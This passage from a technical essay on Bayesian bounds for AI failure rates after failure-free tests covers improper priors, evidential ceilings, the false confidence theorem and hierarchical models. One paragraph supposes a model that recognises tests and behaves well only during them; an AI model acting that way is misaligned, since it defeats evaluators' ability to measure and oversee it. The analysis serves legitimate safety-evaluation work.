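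A program that evaluates the posterior numerically on a grid of failure rates implicitly sets a floor at the lowest positive rate on the grid. Suppose the grid is logarithmic and goes down to about 2 × 10^−308, the smallest number that standard double-precision arithmetic stores at full accuracy. The upper bound after 1,000 clean trials is then about 3 in 10^19. This bound reflects how computers store numbers and has little to do with the system under test.

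Many Bayesian programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly through the possible values and visits each region in proportion to its posterior weight. On the log-odds scale, the Haldane posterior is flat down to minus infinity, so the sampler drifts towards ever lower rates and never settles. When the run stops, the program summarises the values it visited as if they came from a proper distribution. The longer the run, the lower the bound on the failure rate tends to be. Kass and Wasserman warn that improper posteriors do not always cause visible numerical problems. Berger and colleagues add that a vague proper prior can hide the defect, since the posterior then exists but sits almost entirely next to zero, and the data barely affect it.

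For a single rate, the tester can avoid these problems by checking that a + k and b + n − k are both positive before running any software. Models that estimate rates for many groups of tests at once have no equally simple check.

### Comparing "never fails" with "fails rarely"

Developers sometimes want more than an upper bound and ask whether a clean run shows that the system never fails. No proper beta prior can support that conclusion, because they all give zero probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Under a uniform prior, if the first n trials succeed, the probability that all N trials succeed is (n + 1)/(N + 1). For any fixed n, this goes to zero as N grows, a consequence that *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) describes as hard for scientists to accept.

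J. B. S. Haldane himself proposed the remedy in 1932. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), he used a mixture prior that puts some probability on a value of exactly zero and spreads the rest over a continuous range. A clean run of n tests then has probability 1 if the system never fails, and (1 − p)^n averaged over the continuous part of the prior if it sometimes fails. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the Bayes factor, which multiplies the prior odds that the system never fails.

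With a uniform prior under the second hypothesis, the average is 1/(n + 1), so the Bayes factor is n + 1. After 1,000 clean trials the Bayes factor is 1,001, and a tester who started with even odds is 99.9% sure that the system never fails. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) extends the calculation to beta priors that favour one end of the scale. For a Beta(1,α) prior on the failure rate, the Bayes factor in favour of never failing is n/α + 1. The table applies this and other priors to 1,000 clean trials, starting from even odds.

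| Prior on the rate if the system sometimes fails | Chance of a clean run | Bayes factor | Probability that it never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.1% | 1,001 | 99.9% |
| Jeffreys | 1.8% | 56 | 98.2% |
| Beta(1,100), mean about 1% | 9.1% | 11 | 91.7% |
| Beta(1,1000), mean about 0.1% | 50% | 2 | 66.7% |
| Log-uniform, floor of 1 in a million | 46% | 2.2 | 69% |
| Log-uniform, floor of 1 in a billion | 64% | 1.6 | 61% |

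The 99.9% is so high because the uniform prior favours high failure rates, which the clean run easily rules out. A log-uniform prior gives substantial weight to systems that fail too rarely to show up in 1,000 trials, and these are almost as likely as a perfect system to produce a clean run. As the prior's lower limit approaches zero, the probability falls back to the tester's initial 50%, in line with a general result by Bioche and Druilhet.

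The uniform prior also makes the mixture very optimistic about the failure rate. After 1,000 clean trials, the uniform prior alone gives a 1 in 1,002 probability that the next trial fails. Moving half the prior probability to "never fails" reduces this to about 1 in a million. (Haldane's own formula gives twice that because of an error, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* corrects.) With the mixture, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate reaches exactly zero after only 18 clean trials.

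An improper prior can't be used to compare a nonzero failure rate with "never fails", even if it works well for estimation. Martino and Llorente (2026) explain why in *A note on the area under the likelihood and the fake evidence*. An improper prior has no natural scale, so one can multiply all its weights by any constant c. In a posterior for the failure rate, c appears in both the numerator and denominator and cancels. In the comparison with "never fails", it does not cancel, because only one of the two hypotheses contains it. For example, Beta(1,0), which gave exactly the frequentist upper bound, has weights c/(1 − p), and its Bayes factor after 1,000 clean trials is 1,000/c. This favours a perfect system by 1,000 to 1 if c is 1 and counts against it by 1,000 to 1 if c is a million, and neither the data nor the prior determines c.

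Giving the prior a generous upper limit makes it proper but doesn't remove this arbitrariness. Suppose an agent has run for 1,000 hours without an incident, and the tester uses a flat prior on the incident rate from zero to some limit. With a limit of one incident per hour, the posterior upper bound is 3 per 1,000 hours and the Bayes factor in favour of "never" is 1,000. Raising the limit to 100 per hour leaves the upper bound unchanged but increases the Bayes factor to 100,000. Martino and Llorente conclude that diffuse priors, which people choose because they seem uninformative, are highly informative when comparing models.

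The tester therefore needs a proper prior for how often a system of this kind fails if it can fail at all, and has to defend that prior as a factual claim. The tester also has to defend the prior probability that the failure rate is exactly zero. Giving zero some probability may be reasonable for a filter that provably blocks every output of a certain form, and some safety engineers do this for software that might be perfect. But a language model that samples its words at random usually gives even very unwanted outputs some tiny probability. For most decisions, the difference between a zero rate and a tiny one hardly matters, because a system that fails once in a trillion trials would be as acceptable as a perfect one.

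## What the posterior claims about very small rates and large deployments

A developer about to release a system after 1,000 clean trials usually wants to know more than the upper bound on its failure rate, because a rate far below the bound can still cause many failures in a million uses. People use "the tail" for at least three probabilities. The first is the probability that the failure rate is above the reported bound, which is 5% by construction for a Bayesian 95% bound. The second is the probability that the failure rate is below a tiny target, such as one in a million. The third is the probability that the system fails at least once in a given number of future uses. The table compares these for the uniform and Jeffreys priors and for a log-uniform prior with a floor of one in a billion.

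| Prior | 95% upper bound | Rate below 1 in 10,000 | Rate below 1 in a million | At least one failure in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.30% | 9.5% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Jeffreys | 0.19% | 35% | 3.6% | 97% |
| Log-uniform | 0.04% | 86% | 52% | 52% |

The two 52% figures match only because this example uses round numbers. The upper bounds differ by a factor of seven, but the probabilities of a rate below one in a million differ by a factor of more than 500.

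### What 1,000 clean trials can distinguish

A run of 1,000 trials with no failures is almost as likely at a failure rate of one in 10,000 as at one in 100,000 (the likelihood ratio is 0.91). A tester who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should give the higher one a probability of 48% afterwards, and a tester who started at 99% for the higher rate should still be at 98.9%.

Comparing rates that are further apart doesn't help much, because no system can have more than a 100% chance of a clean run. The likelihood ratio of a failure rate p to any lower rate is therefore at least (1 − p)^n after n clean trials. For a rate of one in 100,000 and 1,000 trials, this limit is 0.99, so the clean run shifts the odds between that rate and any lower one, including zero, by about 1% at most. A failure would be far more informative, since one failure in 1,000 trials would multiply the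 odds of one in 10,000 against one in 100,000 by 9.1. Shifting them tenfold in the other direction would take about 25,600 clean trials.

Kaur calls this kind of limit an evidential ceiling, meaning the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds between an unacceptable and an acceptable failure rate on a fixed testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, a clean run is the strongest possible evidence of safety, so its likelihood ratio sets the ceiling. Rescoring or aggregating the same outputs can't raise it. In the earlier example of 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run has a ratio of 0.77 and a single failure has a ratio of 1.54, so the failure is stronger evidence. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, the clean run is stronger evidence and favours the lower rate by a factor of 14. A single failure also favours the lower rate, by a factor of seven, because a system with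 a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times.

Kaur also calculates how many clean trials it takes to reduce the odds of the unacceptable rate by a given factor when the acceptable rate is half as high.

| Unacceptable rate | Odds halved | Odds cut tenfold | Odds cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
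| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

With at most 100,000 trials, a run with no failures can't halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks in such categories and look for other kinds of evidence. The 100,000 limit is an assumption about cost, so a developer who can automate millions of trials could test for lower rates.

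Which column applies depends on the prior and on the losses from each kind of error. Under Kaur's rule, the required factor is the ratio of the loss from releasing an unsafe system to the loss from delaying a safe one, multiplied by the prior odds that the system is unsafe. A regulator who sets that ratio at 100 and starts from even odds needs the hundredfold reduction. With the same ratio, a regulator who starts at nine to one in favour of safety needs a factor of only about 11.

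A better test can provide more evidence than a longer one. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of an expert red-teaming campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure if an unsafe model failed on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%. But the testers have to know the campaign's two success rates. Kaur suggests measuring the success rate against unsafe models by testing a model known to have the dangerous capability, and finds that developers almost never report this rate.

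### Is the failure rate below one in a million?

Under the uniform prior, the probability that the failure rate is above one in a million after 1,000 clean trials is (1 − 10^−6)^1001, or 99.9%. Taken at face value, this means that a system with a perfect record almost certainly fails more than once per million trials on average. The data don't support that conclusion, because a clean run is at least 99.9% likely if the failure rate is one in a million or lower, and less likely if it is higher.

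The high figure comes from the prior, which assigned a probability of 99.9999% to rates above one in a million before the test. The clean run did raise the probability of a lower rate about a thousandfold, from 0.0001% to 0.1%. Under the log-uniform prior, the probability of a rate below one in a million started at 33% and rose to 52%. Neither final figure is a finding about the system, so a safety report that quotes one should also give the starting figure.

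Testers can settle the question with data, but only by running far more trials. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure under the uniform prior, 1.9 million under the Jeffreys prior and 770,000 under the log-uniform prior.

### The chance of at least one failure in deployment

If the failure rate p is known, the chance of at least one failure in m independent uses is 1 − (1 − p)^m. For a million uses, this is 63% at a rate of one in a million and 9.5% at one in 10 million. When the rate is unknown, the tester averages over the posterior, which gives the predictive probability. Under the uniform prior, the posterior density after n clean trials is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, so

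P(no failure in m uses) = ∫ (1 − p)^m × (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. For n = 1,000 and m = 1,000,000 this is 1,001/1,001,001, or 0.1%, which leaves a 99.9% chance of at least one failure. Under the Jeffreys prior, the chance of no failure is close to √(n/(n + m)), or 3.2%. Under the log-uniform prior it is the ratio of two areas, one under (1 − p)^(n + m)/p and the other under (1 − p)^n/p, both starting at the floor. The areas are 6.33 and 13.24, so the chance of no failure is 48%.

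The table gives the chance of at least one failure after 1,000 clean trials.

| Future uses | Uniform | Jeffreys | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 29% | 5.2% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 70% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 97% | 52% |

Even for a deployment no longer than the test, the priors give chances of failure that differ by a factor of ten. For a million uses, the result also depends heavily on the floor of the log-uniform prior. A floor of one in a million gives a 97% chance of failure, and a floor of one in a trillion gives 34%. A developer could therefore report either figure, or anything in between, from the same test without making an arithmetical mistake.

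Bringing the chance of any failure in a million uses down to 5% takes 19 million clean trials under the uniform prior, 9.3 million under the Jeffreys prior and 3.4 million under the log-uniform prior with its floor back at one in a billion. Under all three, the test has to be several times longer than the deployment. A developer whose only evidence is a clean run can't promise that a large deployment will have no failures. Limiting the number or severity of failures is a more realistic aim.

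Replacing the posterior with a single number can give a very different answer. The mean failure rate under the log-uniform posterior is about 75 in a million. Putting that rate into 1 − (1 − p)^m makes at least one failure in a million uses nearly certain, but the correct probability is 52%. The mean is high because the posterior puts some probability on rates that would cause hundreds of failures, even though the chance of none is nearly even. Winkler and colleagues make the same point about planning further trials, where the number of future events follows a beta-binomial distribution if the posterior is a beta distribution.

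Tuyl and colleagues point out that the rule of three's bound of 3/n limits the average number of failures in a second sample of n trials to three, and the actual number varies around that average. Some writers have made the related mistake of concluding from the bound that the second sample should contain at most three failures. If the true rate were exactly 3/n, it would contain more than three about 35% of the time.

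Under the uniform prior with large n, the chance of no failures in the second sample is 1/2, the chance of exactly one is 1/4, the chance of two is 1/8, and so on. The probability is therefore 87.5% for at most two failures, 93.75% for at most three and 96.9% for at most four. Using frequentist prediction limits, Tuyl and colleagues find that the misused rule's confidence ranges from 87.5% to 93.75%, the same two figures, and they suggest a "Rule of Four" for the number of events. Under the Jeffreys prior, a limit of two failures is enough for 95%. In a deployment much larger than the test, the variation around the average matters less. For a million uses after 1,000 clean trials, the 95% limit under the uniform prior is about 3,000 failures, which matches the rule of three.

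### When a cautious bound leads to an incautious decision

Using the upper bound in all further calculations can make a danger look smaller, even though the bound errs on the high side. Winkler and colleagues describe a case where this happened. Casey, a co-author's newborn daughter, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her parents needed to know how likely she was to have the disorder.

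That probability depends on how common the disorder is, how often the test detects it and how often the test is positive in a healthy baby. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000, and the test detects 99.9% of cases. The programme had never had a false positive, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000, or 0.023%, on the false-positive rate. Using this bound in Bayes' theorem, Winkler and colleagues report a 1.8% probability that Casey was ill (their inputs actually give 1.7%). Using the observed false-positive rate of zero instead would give 100%.

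Winkler and colleagues instead used a Beta(1,999) prior, based on what they knew about the test and on advice from medical experts. After 13,000 negatives, the posterior mean of the false-positive rate was 1 in 14,000, and the probability of disease was 5.3%. The posterior mean is the right figure here because the calculation uses the probability of a false positive in one healthy baby. The upper bound made false positives look more common than they probably were, so the positive result seemed about a third as serious.

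The same could happen to a team whose monitor for harmful agent behaviour raises its first alarm after checking 13,000 harmless sessions without a false alarm. If the team uses the upper bound as its estimate of the false-alarm rate, it will be too quick to dismiss the alarm. A high estimate is cautious only when a higher rate makes the decision-maker act more carefully.

### The false confidence theorem

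The 99.9% posterior probability that the uniform prior gives to a rate above one in a million is an example of a more general problem. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) studies this problem for collisions in orbit. When two satellites are about to pass close together, analysts estimate their relative position from noisy tracking data and calculate the probability that they will collide. Beyond a certain point, worse data lower this probability, which analysts call probability dilution.

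*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) gives a simplified version. The true relative position is a point in a plane, and the satellites collide if it lies within a distance R of the origin. The measurement adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in each direction. With a flat prior, the posterior is a normal distribution centred on the measured position. As σ grows, the posterior spreads out and less of it falls inside the small collision disc.

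Even if the measurement points to a direct hit, the calculated collision probability is only 1 − e^(−R²/(2σ²)). When σ is ten times R, this is 0.5%, so the analyst will always be at least 99.5% sure that the satellites won't collide. Operators typically move a satellite when the collision probability reaches 1 in 10,000. Once σ exceeds about 71 times R, no measurement can produce a probability that high.

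Cunen and colleagues simulated 100,000 measurements at each noise level for two satellites that were barely on a collision course. With a flat prior, confidence in their safety rose as the noise increased. A frequentist alternative, the confidence distribution, gave more than 95% confidence in safety in only 5% of cases. In one example, the collision distance R was 2, the true distance was 1.99, the measured distance was 5 and σ was 2.5. The flat-prior 90% interval for the distance ran from 2.01 to 9.57, which excluded a collision. The frequentist interval ran from 0 to 8.63.

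The theorem covers any method that turns data into a probability distribution with a bounded, continuous density. For any true value of the unknown quantity and any two percentages below 100, such as 99% and 95%, there is a false claim to which the method will assign at least 99% probability in at least 95% of repeated tests. One such claim is that the quantity lies outside a small enough region around its true value. Because the density is bounded, shrinking the region makes its probability as small as one likes, which leaves almost all the probability on the false claim.

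A test of an AI system can produce false confidence in either direction. Suppose the true failure rate is one in 10 million. With the uniform prior, the tester will be at least 99.9% sure after 1,000 trials that the rate is above one in a million, because even a clean run gives that figure and any failures would raise it. Now suppose the true rate is 0.05% and the tester uses the log-uniform prior with a floor of one in a billion. The system has a 61% chance of a clean run, after which the tester will be 96% sure that the rate is below 0.05%. Underestimating the rate is more dangerous than overestimating it, but it is avoidable when there is only one failure rate to estimate. With the uniform prior, a false claim that the rate is below a given limit reaches 95% probability in only about 5% of tests.

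False confidence is harder to prevent for more complicated quantities. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, found that the more extreme cases involve non-linear functions of several parameters, such as the distance between two satellites. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concludes that false confidence roughly affects claims that place the truth outside a convex region. For example, the claim "no collision" places it outside a disc.

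Even a plain average can be badly wrong if it combines many separately estimated rates, because priors that are harmless individually can together outweigh the data. Suppose a team runs 10 trials in each of 100 task categories and sees no failures. With an independent uniform prior on each category's failure rate, each posterior has a mean of 1/12, or 8.3%. The average of the 100 rates is much less uncertain than any single rate, so the team will be more than 99.9% sure that the average is above 5%. Yet a system with an average failure rate of 5% would have had less than a 1 in 10^22 chance of passing all 1,000 trials.

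### Bayesian replies to the theorem

Bayesians can reasonably object that the false claim in the proof is chosen by someone who already knows the truth. A commenter on the forum post *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* compares this to drawing a small circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would have been right to bet that the bullet would land outside that circle. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, accepts that the theorem only proves that affected claims exist and that some are trivial. His concern is that analysts generally don't know in advance which claims are affected. He also accepts that a genuine proper prior removes the problem. If the prior describes how often each true value really occurs, claims given 99% probability will be true 99% of the time across the cases it covers.

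Another reply is that a low collision probability is reasonable when the data are poor, because collisions are rare. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman compare the situation to two cars parked somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not next to each other, but nobody has established that they are far apart. Hejduk and colleagues work on NASA's collision-avoidance programme and defend using the collision probability to decide when to move a satellite, since every manoeuvre has drawbacks and risks. They also say that a low probability based on poor data does not guarantee safety.

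Morris, Hejduk and Newman show in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation* that the standard calculation contains a hidden flat prior, which is improper and uniform over the whole plane. This prior was not derived from the actual frequency of collisions. They find it defensible as a description of belief but doubt that it describes how often satellites pass at each distance. The difference matters when analysts combine many encounters into the chance of at least one collision, much as a developer does with many uses of an AI system. For NASA's Terra satellite, the combined probabilities implied that the usual manoeuvre rule would remove 91% of the risk, while a frequentist calculation estimated that the rule would detect 71% of collisions. For two other satellites the figures were closer, 46% against 39% and 67% against 70%.

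Morris and colleagues also tried to replace the flat prior with one fitted to the Hubble telescope's past encounters, but the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their code. Even a good fit would leave a problem, because most of the data come from encounters at large distances, while the risk depends on very small distances. A prior built from the failure rates of earlier AI systems will have the same problem at very low rates.

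The replies successfully defend Bayesian reasoning with a well-founded prior. Their support is much weaker for a default prior that a tester picked for convenience, since nobody believes that the failure rates of real AI systems are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Part of the difficulty is that probabilities must add up to 100%, so a tester who gives "below one in a million" a low probability must give "above one in a million" a high one, even when the test provides almost no evidence about either. It is better to report the upper bound without saying how likely the different rates below it are.

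### Catastrophes that have never happened

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 online essay, takes the dependence on priors further. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks would give it a similar value based on the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid impact is canonical because routine observations of orbits bear directly on it, but the essay argues that the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe is not. Under both a framework that predicts disaster and one that predicts safety, we would expect no disaster so far. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore close to 1 and each side keeps its prior odds, an effect the essay calls evidential screening.

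New evidence may not bring the two sides closer either. If a model discovers many software vulnerabilities, one side may conclude that capabilities are growing faster than control, while the other expects the warning to prompt regulation. The essay treats each framework as a programming language and gives more prior weight to hypotheses that are shorter to write in it. The length of the program needed to translate between the two languages then limits how far the frameworks' odds can differ. This limit is loose in practice, because even 20 bits would let the odds differ by a factor of about a million.

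For ordinary failure rates, the essay's argument is too strong. A run of 1,000 clean trials barely distinguishes a failure rate of one in 10,000 from one in 100,000, but 25,600 clean trials shift the odds tenfold, and further clean trials keep shifting them. The same applies to a catastrophe with a constant yearly risk. According to the essay, even a thousand years without disaster would not outweigh the priors, but if the risk were 1% a year, such a record would occur only 0.004% of the time. The claim holds only if, under the dangerous hypothesis, the disaster comes after the period of observation, for example because it requires capabilities that no system has yet.

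Some hypotheses about AI systems have this form. Suppose a tester suspects that a model recognises tests and behaves well during them, but would fail often in deployment. That model would be as likely as a safe one to pass 1,000 trials or a million. The likelihood ratio therefore stays at 1 however long the test is, and a pass leaves the tester's suspicion unchanged.

The essay's remedy is to look for precursors, events that both sides agree must come before a catastrophe and whose meaning they settle before the test. Agreeing that a precursor is necessary does not alone lower the bound. If 1,000 trials contain no precursor, the upper bound is still 0.3% for both the precursor rate and the failure rate. Precursors are more useful when they are common enough to count and testers can start new trials from them, as in the checkpoint tests that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues model. If 20 of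 1,000 trials reach the precursor, its rate is at most about 2.9%. If 1,000 further trials start from that point and none fails, the chance of failure after the precursor is at most 0.3%. Multiplying the two bounds gives a failure rate of at most about 0.009%, with at least 90% confidence, provided that the prepared starting points behave like those that arise in deployment.

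## Building a proper prior from earlier models and related tests

An informative prior is a proper prior that describes what the tester knew before the test, usually from similar systems. In the contrast-agent example from Winkler and colleagues, an informative prior lowered the upper bound from 1.8% to 0.11%. In AI testing, the prior evidence could come from an earlier model, other categories of the same test, or public benchmark results. In each case the tester has to justify the link to the new system and check that the fitted prior expresses it.

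### What the contrast-agent prior assumed

Elicitation is the process of turning an expert's judgements into a prior. Winkler and colleagues set the prior mean at 0.15%, the known risk of the old agent, and assumed a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%, five times the old one. They fitted a beta distribution to these two judgements and got Beta(0.042, 27.96), which is equivalent to 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. Adding the new agent's 167 patients without a reaction gives Beta(0.042, 194.96), with a mean of 0.022% and an upper bound of 0.11%.

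Much of the gain came from the prior, which gave a bound of 0.75% before any patient data, less than half of what the rule of three gives after 167 patients. Nearly all of the improvement comes from starting with 0.042 imaginary reactions instead of the uniform prior's one. Changing only that number, to make a Beta(0.042, 1) prior, would have given a bound of 0.12% after the same 167 patients.

A value of a that low has a side effect that was not part of either judgement. Half of the probability in Beta(0.042, 27.96) lies below a risk of one in 700 million. An expert who holds this prior believes there is a 50% chance that the new agent is at least about a million times safer than the old one. Winkler and colleagues suggest that testers can also ask the expert for a 5th percentile. That question would have exposed the problem here, because the 5th percentile of the fitted prior is about 2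 in 10^33.

More than one prior fits the two judgements. Beta(0.224, 149.1) has the same mean (0.15%) and 95th percentile (0.75%), but its median is about 1 in 4,800, much closer to what "similar to the old agent" suggests. After 167 clean patients, it gives an upper bound of 0.35%, three times the published figure. Winkler and colleagues varied the strength of the prior (a + b, the number of imaginary patients) from 1 to 5,000 with the mean held at 0.15%, and the bound never exceeded 0.4%. So knowledge of the old agent does justify a bound well below 1.8%, provided that the new agent resembles it, though a fivefold reduction is easier to defend than a sixteenfold one.

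### When a prior centred on a small rate misses it

The same fault can make a credible interval miss the true rate most of the time. Xue, Zito and Miller (2024), in *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary*, consider an analyst who expects an event rate of about 0.1% and chooses Beta(0.01, 9.99), a prior with that mean and a strength of ten trials. If the true rate is exactly 0.1% and the analyst runs 100 trials, the 95% credible interval contains the true rate only about 10% of the time.

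If the true rate is 0.1%, 90.5% of such tests produce no events. After a test with no events, the upper bound is 0.003%, about 33 times lower than the true rate. The interval therefore contains the true rate only in the 9.5% of tests that produce an event. Weakening the prior to be more cautious makes this worse, because when the mean is small, a weaker prior puts most of its probability even closer to zero and leaves the mean far out in the upper tail.

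For a given strength, Xue and colleagues instead choose the beta distribution with the highest density at the expected rate. For 0.1% and a strength of ten, this gives roughly Beta(0.23, 9.77), and coverage stays high over a wide range of true rates. The distribution is so skewed that its mean, 2.3%, is a poor guide to its centre. After 1,000 trials without a failure, this prior gives an upper bound of 0.11% and the earlier one gives 0.0003%, although both were built from an expected rate of about 0.1%.

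Xue and colleagues report that matching the median of a beta prior to the expected rate also works reasonably well. Experts may find a median easier to judge than a mean. Whichever method testers use, they should compute the prior's median and a low percentile and ask the expert whether those numbers are believable.

### Ten categories with no failures

Other parts of the same test are another source of prior evidence. Suppose a team divides failures into ten categories that matter equally, runs 100 trials in each and sees no failures. If it gives each category its own independent uniform prior, the upper bound on the average failure rate is 1.5%. If it pools the 1,000 trials and uses one uniform prior, the bound is 0.30%. The first bound is higher because each uniform prior adds one imaginary failure, so ten separate priors add ten.

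The pooled bound of 0.30% on the average failure rate holds even if the categories' rates differ. For a given average, ten categories are most likely to produce a clean record when their rates are equal, so any differences make a clean record stronger evidence against a high average. But the bound doesn't apply to privacy leaks or any other single category, because a category with a failure rate of 2.9% still has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 of its trials.

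A hierarchical model is meant to use all the trials while letting the categories differ. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds one for success rates, and it works the same way for failures. Each category's failure count follows a binomial distribution with its own failure rate. These rates are drawn from a beta distribution, Beta(rm, r(1 − m)), where m is the mean rate for categories of this kind and r measures how closely the rates cluster around m. Since m and r are unknown, they get their own priors, called hyperpriors.

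Bayes' theorem then updates everything together. The counts from all categories inform m and r, and these in turn inform each category's rate. For given values of m and r, the estimate for a category with n trials is

(1 − B) × observed rate + B × m, where B = r/(r + n).

If a category has two failures in 100 trials, m is 0.3% and r is 100, then B is one half and the estimate is 1.15%, midway between the category's observed rate of 2% and m. The more data a category has, the more its estimate depends on its own failure rate and the less it depends on the other categories. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate the rate for the whole system by weighting each category by how often users are expected to need it.

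The common description of this as a compromise between separate and pooled estimates is fair when some categories have failures, but it can be wrong when none do. The table shows 95% upper bounds for the ten categories without failures at several fixed values of r, with a uniform prior on m.

| Similarity of categories (r) | Average rate of the ten tested categories | Mean rate for categories of this kind (m) |
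|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 5.7% |
| 10 | 0.18% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 0.26% | 0.43% |
| 1,000 | 0.29% | 0.31% |
| Identical | 0.30% | 0.30% |

The right-hand column bounds the expected failure rate in a new, untested category. Its values are sensible, since we learn less about a new category from the ten tested ones when categories are less alike. The middle column is harder to accept, because allowing the categories to differ lowers the bound on the tested ones to about a third of the pooled bound without any new trials. The bound falls because, when r is small, the beta distribution puts most categories' failure rates near 0 or near 1. A single trial without a failure is then strong evidence against a rate near 1, which leaves mostly rates near 0, as in the example from Xue and colleagues.

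The data will not correct a poor choice of r. Ten categories with no failures are about 18 times more probable under r = 1 than under r = 1,000. This is because the uniform prior on m makes high average failure rates plausible, and a low r lets a category show no failures even when the average is high. A team that uses a hierarchical model on a test with no failures should therefore also report the pooled bound and explain any lower figure.

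The UK AI Security Institute developed HiBayES, a hierarchical framework for AI evaluations. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe it as a set of regression models with partial pooling across the levels of an evaluation. They criticise it for relying on non-informative priors and for leaving out how often each kind of task occurs in use. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies HiBayES to check whether ending an evaluation early changes its conclusions. It compares full runs of 2,000 trials with shortened versions and pools the differences in a hierarchical model, which helps settle comparisons that were unclear on their own. This is a good use of partial pooling, but comparing average scores is much easier than putting an upper limit on a failure rate when no failures were observed.

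The alternative from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues allows informative priors and reports a range of posteriors instead of one. It links subdomains such as Python and C++ but treats broad domains such as coding and law as independent, on the grounds that they draw on different skills. Independence may be a reasonable assumption for ability, but for rare failures it can recreate the problem with separate priors at the level of broad domains, since each domain's prior adds its own imaginary failures to the total.

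### Improper priors at the upper level

Analysts often give m and r improper priors, hoping they will have little influence. For a single failure rate, a quick check of the counts shows whether the posterior exists. *Data-dependent Posterior Propriety of Bayesian Beta-Binomial-Logit Model* (Tak and Morris, 2015) gives the equivalent conditions for hierarchical models, which depend on the number of mixed groups, those with at least one failure and at least one pass.

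| Prior on m | Prior on r | Some mixed groups | Every group clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper | Proper | Valid | Valid |
| Flat in log-odds | Proper | Valid | No valid posterior |
| Proper | Proportional to 1/r² | Valid with two or more | No valid posterior |
| Flat in log-odds | Proportional to 1/r² | Valid with two or more | No valid posterior |
| Any | Proportional to 1/r | No valid posterior | No valid posterior |

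The conditions in the table apply to models without further explanatory variables. When every category in an evaluation is clean, they require a proper prior on both m and r.

As with the Haldane prior, a clean record can't cancel the infinite weight that a flat prior on the log-odds puts near m = 0. A clean record doesn't rule out any value of r either. The probability of ten clean categories tends to (1 − m)^10 as r approaches zero and to (1 − m)^1000 as r grows. Neither limit is zero, so if the prior puts infinite weight at either end of r's range, that weight remains in the posterior. A category with both passes and failures helps because it is nearly impossible when r is close to zero, where each category should fail almost always or almost never.

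Tak and Morris found that two published analyses had used the 1/r prior, which never gives a valid posterior, and that another paper had wrongly claimed its posterior was valid for all data. The standard textbook *Bayesian Data Analysis* recommends a prior proportional to 1/r^1.5 and requires one mixed group. Tak and Morris say that two are necessary, but their argument treats the area under 1/√r next to zero as infinite. It is finite, so one mixed group is enough. Clean evaluations meet neither condition, so this prior fails for them.

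A proper prior on r solves the mathematical problem but does not make the result trustworthy. Several analysts have used 1/(1 + r)², which puts half its probability on values of r below 1. In the ten-category example, this prior gives more weight to values of r at which the bound on the tested categories is 0.11% or lower.

### Priors from public evaluation results

Public benchmark results might provide a prior without any expert judgement. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, tried this in a competition to predict AI systems' benchmark performance. For each system and benchmark, their program had access to up to 31 results and had to predict the rest. It started from a Beta(2m, 2(1 − m)) prior, which has mean m and the weight of two observations, and took m from about 17.7 million public responses. Where it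 had enough data on the named model, it used that model's average, weighting every benchmark equally. Otherwise it used the overall average of 50.7%.

The competition scored predictions by their squared error (the Brier score), averaged over test sizes from 0 to 31 results. In its single official run, the program scored 0.188, 24.6% better than the 0.25 scored by a reference program that always answers 50%, whatever results it sees. In a separate comparison on 79 public pairs of systems and benchmarks, Ergun and colleagues replaced the fitted prior mean with a constant 50%, which turns the prior into the uniform prior. This improved the score slightly, from 0.2003 to 0.1996. The gain over the reference program therefore seems to come from updating on the revealed results, and the millions of public responses added nothing measurable on that panel. Giving the public averages more weight made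 the predictions worse, with a score of 0.229 at a weight of 32 observations.

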